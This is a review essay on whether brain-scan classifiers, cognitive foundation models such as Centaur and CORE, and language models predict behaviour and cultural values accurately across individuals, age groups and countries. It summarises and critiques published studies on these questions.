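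Finally, a model may lack the human limit that produces the behavior. People can hold only a few items in working memory, which keeps information available for immediate use, whereas a language model can look back at every word in its prompt. Suppose the model recalls all ten words on a list, while thirty-year-olds recall seven and five-year-olds recall three. Its error is three words for the adults and seven for the children, so its superhuman memory matters more when it takes children's tests. Training a model on records of children's mistakes could teach it to imitate forgetting, but the imitation might fail on an unfamiliar task. A more direct solution is to limit the model's memory, for instance by removing earlier words from its input.

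### Brain scans and people who defy the profile

Several of these problems occur together in models that predict cognitive test scores from brain scans. In *Brain–phenotype models fail for individuals who defy sample stereotypes* (*Nature*, 2022), Greene, Shen and colleagues investigated whose scores these models get wrong. They scanned 129 people at Yale, at rest and during six tasks, divided each brain into 268 regions and calculated how closely the activity of each pair of regions rose and fell together. They then trained classifiers on these patterns to sort people into high and low scorers on 16 measures, including vocabulary and reasoning. They tested each classifier on a person it had not been trained on, and repeated the procedure 100 times with different training samples.

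The classifiers beat chance on 14 of the 16 measures. They were right 68 percent of the time on average when using the most informative scan for each measure. For most measures, they classified most people correctly in run after run but consistently misclassified a smaller group, largely regardless of which task those people had done in the scanner.

The people in this smaller group tended not to fit the typical profile of a high or low scorer. Among participants the classifiers labeled correctly, those with more education usually scored higher. The classifiers often mislabeled educated people with low scores and less educated people with high scores. They also tended to mistake high-scoring participants who did not identify as white for low scorers, and low-scoring white participants for high scorers, although they were not given participants' race. Age and head movement showed similar patterns.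 Greene and colleagues found broadly similar trends in two other American datasets, of 163 and 664 people. They concluded that such models often predict a combination of the test score and characteristics that usually accompany it. In most cases, though, scores remained related to the brain patterns after the researchers controlled for those characteristics, so the models had probably learned something about cognition too.

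Greene and colleagues argue that the relationship between brain and score ran in the opposite direction in the people the classifiers got wrong. They found no consistent difference in brain organization between these people and those the classifiers got right. They trained a classifier on the well-predicted people in one dataset and reversed it, so that connections that had counted toward a high score now counted against it. The reversed classifier correctly classified 64 percent of the poorly predicted people in one pair of datasets and 76 percent in another.

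The sorting could produce much of this result by itself. People were placed in the poorly predicted group because a model had predicted the opposite of their true label, so reversing a similar model's predictions will tend to give the right label for them. *Behavior can be decoded across the cortex when individual differences are considered* avoids this problem by analyzing each person separately. In one dataset, for half of the brain regions, high activity went with slower responses in at least one person and faster responses in at least one other. That figure fell to 0.5 percent under the strictest correction for chance findings, so the evidence for true reversals is limited.

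The scores may also reflect different mental processes. Greene and colleagues cite research showing that how many digits or words native English speakers can hold in mind depends on how fast they can silently rehearse them. The link is much weaker among native Mandarin speakers, who do better overall. A single model trained on both groups would blend two ways of remembering.

A later study, *Predicting cognitive functioning in early psychosis* (O'Neill, Pax and colleagues, 2025), partly supports the main finding. Its models misclassified about a third of the 92 patients in more than half of the runs. For overall cognition, errors were related to two of eight characteristics: parents' socioeconomic status among low scorers and time on antipsychotic medication among high scorers. Both relationships were marginal, and with eight characteristics and two groups of scorers, about one such result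 would be expected by chance.

An obvious possible explanation in this field is that minorities are scarce in the training data. *Replicability and generalizability in population psychiatric neuroimaging* reports that three of the field's most important samples are 73, 76 and 95 percent white. Li, Bzdok and colleagues (2022) tested this explanation in *Cross-ethnicity/race generalization failure of behavioral prediction from resting-state functional connectivity*, using a large cohort of American children aged 9 to 11. They compared Black and white children with similar scores and other characteristics. Models trained only on white children predicted white children better on 25 of 36 measures and Black children better on one. The gap was smaller but remained when the researchers trained on the same number of Black children instead (18 and 8) or on equal numbers of both (22 and 5).

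Some of the remainder may come from differences in how widely scores vary. In *Racialized Heteroscedasticity in Neuroimaging Features, Behavior Measures, and Neuroimaging-Based Predictive Models*, Fields, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2026) studied 4,736 children from the same cohort and found that Black children's scores varied more than white children's on 27 of 36 measures. They attribute such differences to unequal social conditions rather than to race itself. In their simulations, a group with more widely spread scores had larger squared errors even when the relationship between brain and behavior was identical in both groups. In the real data, their models predicted 20 measures better than chance. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was higher for Black children on 15 of these, but their squared errors were larger on 18. Which group a model appears to predict better can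 therefore depend on how researchers measure accuracy.

The scans are another possible source of error. *How does machine learning bias in prediction of behavioral phenotypes relate to individual characteristics?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined predictions of more than 100 measures in three cohorts and found that errors were consistently related to head movement, head shape and sex or gender. Recruiting a more diverse sample would not by itself correct errors caused by head movement.

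Brain-based models can still work in samples quite unlike the one they were trained on. In *Brain-phenotype predictions can survive across diverse real-world data*, Adkinson, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained models on three groups of young Americans that differed in age range, ethnic makeup, symptoms and tests. Models trained on one group predicted language ability in the others with correlations of 0.13 to 0.35, and for two of the groups the best predictions came from a model trained on a different group. These correlations are modest, and each describes a whole sample, so the models could still fail consistently for some people in it.

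## How well do models predict behaviour in psychology experiments, and for whom?

Cognitive foundation models now predict people's choices in laboratory experiments better than nearly all the specialized models psychologists built by hand. Most of the evidence comes from averages over tens of thousands of participants. The largest dataset records many participants' ages and nationalities, but its creators did not report how accurately models predict choices within any age group or nationality.

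### How Centaur learned from experiments

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built Centaur by training Llama 3.1 70B, a 70-billion-parameter language model from Meta, on a dataset of 160 experiments called Psych-101. They chose experiments that had public records of every choice and that they could put into words without losing much information, then transcribed each one by hand. The dataset covers 60,092 participants and 10,681,650 choices. Most of the experiments concern learning and decision-making. In a bandit task, for example, a participant chooses repeatedly between slot machines and learns from the payouts which one is better.

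Retraining all 70 billion parameters would have been expensive, so the team froze them and trained small additions called low-rank adapters. A layer of a language model multiplies its input *X* by a large table of weights, *W*. The adapter adds a correction made from two thin tables, *L*₁ and *L*₂, to give the output *Y*:

*Y* = *XW* + α*XL*₁*L*₂,

where α sets the strength of the correction. If a layer has 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs, *W* contains about 67 million weights. In Centaur, *L*₁ has only eight columns and *L*₂ only eight rows, so for such a layer they would contain 131,072 weights between them, about 0.2 percent as many. Across the whole model, the adapters added 0.15 percent to the number of parameters.

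Training scored Centaur only on its predictions of participants' responses, not on the rest of the transcript. One pass through the data took about five days on one graphics processor. Nearly all of Centaur's parameters still come from Llama, so it could inherit gaps in Llama's training data as well as in the experiments.

### New participants and new tasks

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90 percent of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the other 10 percent. Its average negative log-likelihood was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for the hand-built models. This means Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64 percent to what people did, while Llama gave about 56 percent and the hand-built models about 57 percent. Centaur beat the hand-built models in all but one experiment.

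That comparison somewhat favored Centaur. Each hand-built model had to use the same settings for everyone, such as a single learning rate, because it was tested on people who weren't in its training data. Centaur could adapt to each person as more of their choices appeared in the transcript.

The team also tested Centaur on tasks that were missing from Psych-101. In one experiment in the dataset, participants choose spaceships that take them to planets in search of treasure. On a version with magic carpets instead of spaceships, Centaur scored 0.51 and a hand-built model scored 0.61 (lower is better). On a bandit task with three slot machines, Centaur scored 0.42, while a model fitted to a two-machine task scored 0.98. Centaur did worse on logical reasoning, scoring 1.65 on questions based on the American law school admission test, compared with Llama's 1.92. A score of 1.65 corresponds to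 a typical probability of 19 percent for the answer people gave, about what guessing would achieve on a question with five options.

Centaur can also play through an experiment by itself, with its own choices replacing a person's in the transcript. In one bandit task it earned 54.1 points on average, close to the human average of 52.8. In the spaceship task, some people plan ahead, some repeat choices that were rewarded, and others mix the two. Centaur's simulated runs showed the same range of strategies. This is good evidence against flattening in that task, since a model of the average participant would have missed both extremes.

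The held-out participants had volunteered for the same experiments as the people in the training data, so the main test shows that Centaur can predict the behaviour of other people of the same kind. The later tests varied the task, and the team reported no comparison between populations. Binz and colleagues state that Psych-101 has a strong bias toward WEIRD participants, despite including some cross-cultural studies. They also describe experiments with information about individual differences as neglected, and say they would like to add people's age, personality and socioeconomic status to the transcripts. Their method excludes experiments that don't work as text, which probably rules out much research on toddlers, who respond to toys, pictures and faces.

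### A larger dataset and the effect of post-training

In May 2026, Binz and colleagues released Psych-201, which contains 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants. They had used a public call on social media to invite researchers to contribute data. The additions include a learning task from a study in 11 countries, several experiments that compare children or adolescents with adults, and a study of learning in depression. The dataset also gives each participant's age, nationality and questionnaire answers where the original researchers recorded them.

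The team used Psych-201 to measure how much post-training harms predictions of human behavior. They reported the harm as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. The average *d* was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for models trained to reason step by step, and 0.07 for models trained to handle images. These effects are small. If the scores followed a bell curve, a *d* of 0.14 would mean a randomly chosen prediction from the base model scored better than one from the reasoning model about 54 percent of the time.

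The gap has grown, though. For instruction-trained versions of Qwen, a Chinese family of models, it rose from 0.02 in version 2 to 0.04 in version 2.5, 0.13 in version 3 and 0.16 in version 3.5. The base models improved over the same period. Researchers who switch to the newest assistant may therefore not get a more realistic simulated participant.

Overconfidence may partly explain why post-trained models scored worse. If 70 percent of people choose A and a model gives A a probability of 99 percent, its top answer is right, but it scores badly whenever someone chooses B. Overconfidence alone would not change how often the model's top answer matched the participant's. Post-trained models also did worse on that measure, so their top answer must sometimes have differed from the most common human choice.

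*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) found that the effect of post-training on how well models predict human choices depends on the task. The study compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on 10,050 human decisions in multi-round games, such as bargaining over money. The base model's predictions correlated better with people's choices in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. But post-trained models predicted better about four times as often as base models in single-round games, and about twice as often in choices between lotteries. They also did better in the first round of the multi-round games.

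Shapira and colleagues suggest that post-training pushes predictions toward what people ought to do. This helps when people behave roughly as textbooks prescribe, but fails once they start to retaliate against a greedy opponent or reward a generous one. Participants in Psych-201 gave an average of about 125 responses each, so most of its data probably come from long sessions. That may be why Binz and colleagues found that post-training made predictions worse in every domain they examined.

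Training a model further to match human behavior can also make it more like people. On tasks it had not seen, Centaur improved on its base model by a *d* of 0.28, twice the average decline from training models to reason.

### Do language models expect people to be too rational?

A bet with a 50 percent chance of winning $10 has an expected value of $5, the average payout over many bets. A purely rational gambler who cared only about average winnings would prefer it to a certain $4, but many people would take the $4. Liu, Geng and colleagues asked language models to predict people's choices in 9,831 problems of this kind (*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, 2025, first released in 2024).

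When GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, reasoned step by step to predict people's choices, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule of always picking the higher expected value. People's real choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that rule and about 0.61 with GPT-4o's predictions. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices instead, its answers were less rational and closer to what the humans had done.

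In a second task, the models inferred what a person liked from that person's choices. GPT-4o's inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with those of human participants, who also tend to interpret other people's choices as more rational than they are. A simulated participant's answers can therefore seem human to a researcher even when they don't match how real people behave. Researchers can avoid this error by checking the answers against recorded choices.

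These results concern models from 2024, and later findings are mixed. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave several families of models experiments that economists and psychologists had designed to reveal human biases. Larger and more advanced models responded more like people in tasks about preferences, but often gave the rational answer in tasks about beliefs. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compared the risky choices of recent models with those of people and found that most of the models had a similar appetite for risk and weighed probabilities in a similar way. Both studies examined the models' own choices, whereas the correlation of 0.94 came from asking a model to predict other people's choices. A model might predict people's choices well without choosing as they do, or the reverse.

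A model that overestimates how rational people are will be most wrong about those who depart furthest from the rational choice. Suppose 80 percent of one group and 60 percent of another choose the option with the higher expected value, and a model predicts 95 percent for both. It is off by 15 points for the first group and 35 for the second. Liu and colleagues got much the same result with and without a demographic profile of the decision-maker, so telling the model who is choosing may not correct the error.

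### Does it help to know who the participant is?

The test in which persona prompting hardly changed predictions of individual choices also used data from Psych-201. Binz and colleagues began each transcript with an interview giving the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnosis and questionnaire answers, where available. The benefit ranged from *d* = −0.02 (slightly worse predictions) for one small Llama model to *d* = 0.02 for a much larger one. It was no greater in experiments on development.

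The model could also read the participant's earlier choices, which can partly replace a demographic label. The result therefore doesn't show that demographic facts are useless for predicting people, or that models don't know how groups differ.

A label that divides participants into two equally common groups provides ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of information about each person. For a model that makes the best possible use of earlier choices, the label's total benefit over a session cannot exceed that amount, however differently the groups behave. If the groups are very different, the first few choices reveal which one a person belongs to and make the label redundant, while if they are similar, the label adds little from the start. Spread over 125 responses, the benefit is at most 0.0055 nats per response. In Centaur's main test, a difference of 0.14 nats corresponded to a *d* of 0.20, so on that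 scale 0.0055 nats would be a *d* of less than 0.01. Even a label with ten equally common values could add at most 0.018 nats per response, a *d* of about 0.03.

We should therefore expect a result close to zero from a model that uses the transcript well, even if age or nationality makes a large difference to behavior. Real models don't use earlier choices perfectly, and some experiments are short, so a label could have helped more in some cases. The effect could also be small because the models capture little of how seven-year-olds differ from adults. Binz and colleagues don't report a test that separates these explanations, but researchers could score only each participant's first response, or remove the earlier choices and see whether the interview then helps.

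Neither the paper nor its supplement reports accuracy by age, nationality or diagnosis, though they show how many participants there were of each age and nationality. An average over 208,021 people could hide a large failure for a few thousand of them. Because the dataset is public and includes these participants' details, other researchers could calculate the missing scores without recruiting anyone.

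### More participants or more kinds of experiment

When models predict some people badly, the value of collecting more data depends on what is new about the data. Oh and Gobet trained their largest model on a sixteenth of Psych-101, then an eighth, and so on up to the full set. Successive doublings improved its score by 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008 nats. They concluded that more participants of the same kind would add little. Every subset contained people from all 160 experiments, so the result applies to adding people to existing experiments, not to adding new experiments or new populations.

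Model size also made little difference on familiar experiments. Eight of their models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, scored between 0.509 and 0.537 on Psych-101, and their reproduction of Centaur fell in the same range. With larger adapters, a model with 0.6 billion parameters matched Centaur, which has 70 billion.

The same eight models' scores varied much more on 18 Psych-201 experiments they had not been trained on, ranging from 0.788 to 1.033. The typical probability they gave to people's choices fell from around 60 percent on familiar experiments to between 36 and 45 percent on new ones. All 14 models that Oh and Gobet trained had beaten the best untrained base model on Psych-101, but only three did so on the new experiments. High accuracy on familiar tasks is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on unfamiliar ones, and there is no reason to assume that unfamiliar people would be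 easier to predict than unfamiliar tasks.

According to Oh and Gobet, both datasets also lack records that follow the same individual from one experiment to another. Recruiting more volunteers would not fix this. A model can learn that some people explore more in a bandit task and that some discount future rewards steeply, but it cannot learn whether these are the same people. A researcher who wants to predict how one autistic teenager will behave across several tasks would need data that follow the same people across tasks.

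### A much smaller model

*A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* (Binz and Schulz, October 2026) presents CORE, a model built from long-established ideas about memory and learning. CORE has only 452,608 parameters. It converts a transcript into speech sounds and passes them through six layers of memory. Each layer predicts its input from what it has stored, records its prediction error, and gradually forgets old associations.

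The basic learning rule resembles one that psychologists have used since the 1970s:

new expectation = old expectation + β × (outcome − old expectation),

where β is the learning rate. If someone expects a slot machine to pay 4 points and it pays 10, a learning rate of 0.5 moves the expectation to 7. CORE applies a more elaborate version of the rule to numerical codes for the sounds, and calculates its own rates of learning and forgetting from the context.

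Binz and Schulz fitted CORE to 7.0 million choices from Psych-201 and tested it on 597,873 others. Its score works out at 0.44 nats per choice, against 0.65 for Centaur, and it did better than Centaur in 47 of 62 studies. But CORE had an advantage because it had trained on data from other participants in all of those studies, while Centaur had trained only on Psych-101. A fairer comparison is with a small standard network that has the same number of layers. That network scored 0.55, and CORE did better than it in every study.

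CORE was trained only on data from experiments, so it can't have learned stereotypes from the web, but it will reflect whoever took part in those experiments. It also lacks the everyday knowledge that participants bring to the laboratory. When Binz and Schulz used CORE to simulate the original experiments, it reproduced 50 of 67 published effects, including all 11 on exploration but only 7 of 12 on language and social judgment.

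That test provides almost no evidence about differences between people. The simulated participants had no age, gender or diagnosis, so Binz and Schulz excluded any effect that depended on one. For example, the test could not have shown whether the model reproduces a finding that adolescents learn more from rewards than adults do.

### Can a model predict choices without modeling thought?

Helmholtz Munich, Centaur's home institute, presented it in *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think* as a model that both explains how people think and predicts what they do. Many cognitive scientists disagree. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Even Wrong* that Centaur is on the way to "a unified model of behavior *sans* cognition". They hold that a theory of cognition must propose mechanisms that rule out some behavior. For example, no serious theory of memory allows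 people to remember long lists better than short ones, but a network like Centaur could learn to predict that pattern just as easily as the real one, given the data.

Binz and colleagues tested whether Centaur fails to predict non-human behavior. In economic games, it correctly predicted 64 percent of people's choices but only 35 percent of those made by artificial players with matching statistics. Human participants showed the same pattern. This is evidence that Centaur's predictions are specific to people, but it doesn't answer the objection about what the same network would have learned from different data.

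Critics have also questioned whether Centaur's predictions depend on the task at all. People often repeat their last choice or alternate between options, so a model might predict the next key press from the previous ones without using the rest of the transcript. Two early critiques, *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* and *Can Centaur Truly Simulate Human Cognition?*, examined four experiments each. Centaur kept much of its accuracy when the critics reduced the transcript to past choices or removed the instructions.

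Oh and Gobet repeated this kind of test on 27 experiments with their own models. They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing remained after they hid part of the transcript:

*R* = (ln *k* − masked score)/(ln *k* − full score),

where *k* is the number of options and ln *k* is the score for guessing. *R* is 1 if hiding the information makes no difference and 0 if the model is reduced to guessing. With two options, a model that scores 0.49 on the full transcript and 0.59 on the masked one keeps about half its advantage.

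| What the model could read | Advantage retained (*R*) |
|---|---|
| Full transcript | 1.00 |
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 |
| Past choices, with vague phrases in place of what participants saw and the results they got | −0.12 |
| Past choices only | −0.26 |

Removing the instructions barely worsened the models' predictions, as one of the critiques had found. But when the researchers replaced details such as a payout of 30 points with "some points", the models did worse than guessing. Past choices alone were therefore not enough to predict behaviour in most experiments, although they were enough in the sequential tasks where the critics had reported this result.

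A model that simply lacked information could guess and score about zero. Scores below zero suggest that the masked transcripts also disrupted the models' predictions, since the models had trained only on complete ones. Researchers could find out how much past choices reveal by training a new model on the masked transcripts. The test shows that these models use what participants saw and the results they received, but not whether the models use this information as people do.

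In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) use the term "ascription fallacy" for inferring human-like mechanisms from human-like results. An airplane's engines, for example, tell us little about how birds fly. The researchers gave other language models a description of the spaceship task without training them on it, and these models predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. This undercuts the claim that Centaur's accuracy on this task reflects something it learned about the human mind, although the evidence comes from only one task.

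A predictive model can still help people find explanations. In one experiment, participants chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. Binz and colleagues began with a simple rule that people choose the product with more positive ratings and break ties by following the most reliable expert. Centaur predicted the choices better. In every choice that Centaur predicted correctly and the rule did not, the participant had sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. The researchers changed the rule to a weighted combination of its two parts. The revised rule fitted the data as well as Centaur and was still easy to understand.

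But this method finds only patterns the predictive model has learned. If older adults or people in rural Kenya weigh experts differently and the model predicts their behaviour poorly, the comparison may miss that difference.

Mechanisms also matter when a model is applied to a new population. If a memory model has a setting for how fast people forget, a researcher can estimate it for 80-year-olds from a modest experiment and leave the rest of the model unchanged. Centaur has no such setting, so the researcher would have to train it on new transcripts and hope that this changed the right thing. CORE has rates of forgetting, but it calculates them from the text using hundreds of thousands of learned weights. Binz and Schulz acknowledge that CORE's principles are interpretable but its computations are not.

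## Whose culture do language models reproduce when they answer as a person?

International surveys of values and norms record how people in each country answered, so researchers can compare a language model's answers with those from each country. They can ask the model the survey questions without naming a country, to get its default answers, or ask it to answer as people in a particular country would. Models' default answers have tended to be most like those of people in rich Western countries. Naming another country usually moves the answers toward those of people there, but often not far enough.

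### Answers when nobody names a country

In 2023, Atari and colleagues gave a GPT model questions from the World Values Survey, which asks representative samples of adults about religion, trust, politics and family life. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and compared them with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 nations. The model's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, and farthest from those from countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

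"Which Humans?" is best known for comparing how strongly GPT's answers correlated with each nation's average answers to an existing measure of cultural distance from the United States, which covered 49 of the nations. The greater a nation's distance from the United States, the less GPT's answers tended to resemble its people's (r = −0.70). Cultural distance accounts statistically for about half of the variation in similarity between nations (0.70² = 0.49).

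The correlation of −0.70 measures how closely the nations follow a straight line, so the drop in similarity could have been slight or steep. The correlation also does not show that culture caused the drop. Similarity correlated even more strongly with national income per person, at 0.85, and many of the nations culturally closest to the United States are also rich.

The −0.70 comes from the survey answers, although the paper's abstract attributes it to cognitive tasks. The evidence on cognition is more limited. In one task, GPT was given three words, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", and had to choose the two most closely related. Pairing hair with beard groups things by category, which is more common in WEIRD societies, while pairing hair with shampoo groups them by use. Of the 31 human populations compared, those in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland made choices closest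 to GPT's. Nearly all the human data came from visitors to a research website, who may not be typical of their countries.

Atari and colleagues also asked GPT to list ways an average person might complete the sentence "I am…". Like WEIRD participants, it mostly listed personal traits rather than family ties and social roles.

### Everyday norms in 90 societies

Naming the society is a fairer test of what a model has learned about it. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) used a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies, who rated 15 everyday behaviors in each of ten situations, such as arguing at a party or kissing in a public park. The scale ran from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to 2.5 (extremely appropriate). The researchers asked four models to estimate each society's average rating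 for each of the 150 scenarios.

The estimates were good within a single society. Across the 150 scenarios, the correlation between GPT-5's estimates and the survey results averaged 0.89 in Western societies, 0.88 in Latin America, 0.84 in Asia and 0.78 in Africa. All the models showed this decline, but even 0.78 is high, so GPT-5 was largely right about which behaviors people in African societies accept and which they reject.

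The models were much worse at distinguishing one society from another. Their estimates varied less than half as much between societies as the survey ratings did. Within each scenario, the estimates also correlated only weakly with the survey ratings across societies.

| Model | Correlation within societies, West | Correlation within societies, Africa | Correlation across societies | Size of differences between societies, as a share of the survey's |
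|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.27 | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.23 | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.33 | 47% |

The two results are compatible because people everywhere agree about many scenarios. In most societies, for example, laughing is appropriate at a party but not at a funeral. A model that gave every society the worldwide average would therefore rank the scenarios roughly correctly within each society but show no differences between societies. This means a high correlation within one country, such as Kenya, is weak evidence that a model has learned anything specific to that country.

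The models flatten the differences between whole societies. Within each society, their ratings varied more across the scenarios than people's did, so avoidance of extreme numbers does not by itself explain the flattening. Random error in the survey also explains little of it. After Eriksson and colleagues corrected for this error, the models' differences between societies were still only 47 to 54 percent as large as those measured in people.

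Accuracy depended heavily on the behavior. GPT-5's correlation across societies averaged 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more explicitly about cultural differences when they consider a behavior vulgar. A travel guide may warn visitors not to kiss in public but is unlikely to mention how people feel about reading a newspaper at a party. This explanation is plausible but tentative, since the survey covered only 15 behaviors.

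The survey's sample was narrow. On average, 70 percent of a society's participants were students, and the mean age was 28. Eriksson and colleagues found that averages for students alone were almost identical to those for everyone surveyed, and that asking GPT-5 specifically about students hardly improved its accuracy. The models therefore probably did not fail only because they were describing the general public rather than students. But the survey cannot show how well they would predict the norms of other groups in the same countries, such as elderly farmers.

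Models do better on broad values. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, answer ten World Values Survey questions for 40 countries. They converted the answers into positions on a well-known map with two dimensions, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with security and survival to emphasis on tolerance and self-expression. The models generally placed countries close to their latest surveyed positions.

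These ten questions are about differences that people often write about, such as how religious a country is. Averaging several answers also cancels some of the errors. The survey's results have been public for decades, so a model may also have learned a country's place on the map from descriptions of the map itself.

However, the models' picture of each country was several years out of date. They also captured only part of the change that surveys had measured since about 1999, and they rarely reproduced reversals in a trend. Eriksson and colleagues found a similar weakness when they asked models to estimate how norms had changed over two decades. Always guessing that a behavior had become more acceptable would have been right for 56 percent of the scenarios. Only Gemini did better, at 65 percent, while the other three models scored between 46 and 52 percent.

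Models may contain more information about cultural differences than their numerical estimates express, so some of the problem may lie in extracting it. Eriksson and colleagues' test could not rule this out. *The Culture Within* (2026) compared countries by the internal activity they produced in models. Countries that were close by this measure also tended to have similar values in the World Values Survey, with correlations of 0.28 to 0.54 across 43 countries, compared with 0.25 for geographic distance alone.

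### Why are rich countries easier to simulate?

In *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models released in 2023 and 2024 on 160 questions from the World Values Survey. They prompted each model to answer as a member of one of 2,420 groups in 59 countries, defined by characteristics such as age and education. They then compared the probability the model gave each answer with the share of real respondents who chose it. An accuracy score of 1 means the two distributions are identical.

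Average accuracy ranged from 0.54 to 0.74 across the models. For most models, it was higher for countries with higher income per person, wider internet use and better-rated government. Accuracy was high for North America, Europe and Australia, and low for Egypt, Jordan and Iraq. The differences were typically modest, though, with a standard deviation between countries of 3 to 5 percent of a model's average score.

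Small average gaps can hide large errors on single questions. About 60 percent of Americans and over 95 percent of Iraqis in the survey said they trusted their family completely. GLM-4-9B, the most accurate of the nine models overall, predicted around 40 percent for both. On more than half of the questions, its answers for Iraqis were closer to Americans' actual answers than to those of Iraqis.

Researchers disagree about which feature of WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) societies best predicts how closely a model's answers match people's. *Whose Values Prevail?* (Qi, Papyshev and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-3.5 Instruct with people in 64 countries and territories. The match was closer in countries that ranked higher on each feature, but wealth was the strongest predictor when all five were considered together. The model also matched East Asian countries and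 Russia fairly well. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) examined each feature separately and found that the similarity between GPT-3.5's answers and a country's had a rank correlation of 0.42 with democracy and only 0.17 with income. Neither result settles which feature matters, because the five tend to occur together and the two studies used different questions and statistics.

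The East Asian result matters for how researchers design tests because psychologists often use Japan, South Korea or China to represent the non-WEIRD world. A developer who checked a model only against American and Japanese answers could miss its largest errors, which may well be in poorer countries.

A shortage of training text from poorer countries may explain why language models match people there less well, but the evidence is indirect. Qi and colleagues found that the number of internet users in a country was unrelated to how well GPT-3.5 matched its people. Internet freedom explained part of the link between a country's wealth and how well the model matched its people, perhaps because people under censorship publish less of what they think.

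People's answers may also be harder to predict in some places. In Eriksson and colleagues' data, all four models made larger errors for less developed societies. Most or all of this gradient disappeared when the researchers accounted for how unusual a society's norms were and how widely its ratings varied between scenarios. Development and variation in ratings are too closely correlated for the analysis to fully separate their effects. But if unusual norms are the main cause of the errors, adding more text from poor countries in general might not correct them.

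### Does asking in the local language help?

People who write in Arabic or Vietnamese presumably express some of their own society's values, so prompting a model in either language might bring those values out. In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini 13 questions about whether actions such as divorce, tax cheating and political violence can be justified. They used the wording and languages of the original surveys and did not ask the model to answer for a particular country.

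GPT-4o-mini's answers varied considerably between languages but did not reproduce the differences between countries. They matched public opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries. The answers for WEIRD and non-WEIRD countries were closer together than in the surveys, mainly because of questions on sexuality, abortion, divorce and euthanasia. On these questions, the answers in every language clustered around the range typical of WEIRD countries. The paper describes these answers as more restrictive than opinion elsewhere, but this seems inconsistent with its statement that people in WEIRD countries accept such behavior more, so the direction of the shift is less certain than the clustering.

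The method could not have preserved all the differences between countries. Respondents in Argentina and Guatemala both answered the survey in Spanish, so the two countries received identical model scores. More than half of the Nigerian questionnaires were in English, so the answers that represented Australia also made up more than half of Nigeria's score. The result shows that prompting in a country's language is a poor substitute for naming the country, at least in this one small model. It does not show what happens when a prompt does both.

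Jian and colleagues did both, using Chinese, Arabic and Spanish, and accuracy generally improved. In one case, they asked Qwen2.5-72B to answer as Jordanians choosing between freedom and security. In the survey, 90 percent of Jordanians chose security, while 70 percent of Americans chose freedom. The model gave freedom a probability of 100 percent when prompted in English, but gave security 79 percent when prompted in Arabic. However, the Llama-3 models became less accurate for Arabic-speaking countries when prompted in Arabic. In four of the eight models tested, the gains went mostly to particular language groups, which replaced the old inequality with a new one.

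Eriksson and colleagues found that prompting newer models in local languages modestly improved their estimates for 16 societies, raising the correlation across societies by 0.04 to 0.12. The estimated differences between societies also grew, but larger differences are not necessarily more accurate. In a further test with Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey, prompting Claude Opus 4.6 in each society's own language increased the differences in its estimates from 41 to 80 percent of the surveyed size, but the estimates did not follow the surveyed pattern any more closely.

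The language of a question can affect how a model uses a rating scale, whatever country the question concerns. If a model gives slightly higher numbers in Turkish than in German, Turkey and Germany will look different even if the model has learned nothing about either country. Comparing Algeria with Saudi Arabia avoids this problem because people in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the four models reproduced the differences the survey found between these two countries, in English or in Arabic.

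### Do models have answer patterns of their own?

Qi and colleagues found that a model's fit to different countries was related to the countries' wealth and to whether they were Western. This counts against the strongest version of a view they attribute to Boelaert and colleagues (2024), that models have idiosyncratic patterns of response that match no human group. If the responses were entirely idiosyncratic, a model's fit to a country should have little to do with what that country is like.

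A model can be closer to one population than to any other and still be unlike all of them. Atari and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reduced the survey answers to 20 main dimensions of difference. GPT was near WEIRD countries on the two most important dimensions, but it was an outlier among human populations on the third and fourth.

Several later results are consistent with this. GLM-4-9B predicted that 40 percent of people trust their family completely, which was too low for both Iraqis and Americans. In Vicario and colleagues' study, GPT-4o-mini condemned tax cheating, fare dodging and bribery almost absolutely in nearly every language, more strongly than the public does in most countries. Its answers on political violence, which people in nearly all countries reject, were often in the middle of the scale and varied more between countries than people's answers did.

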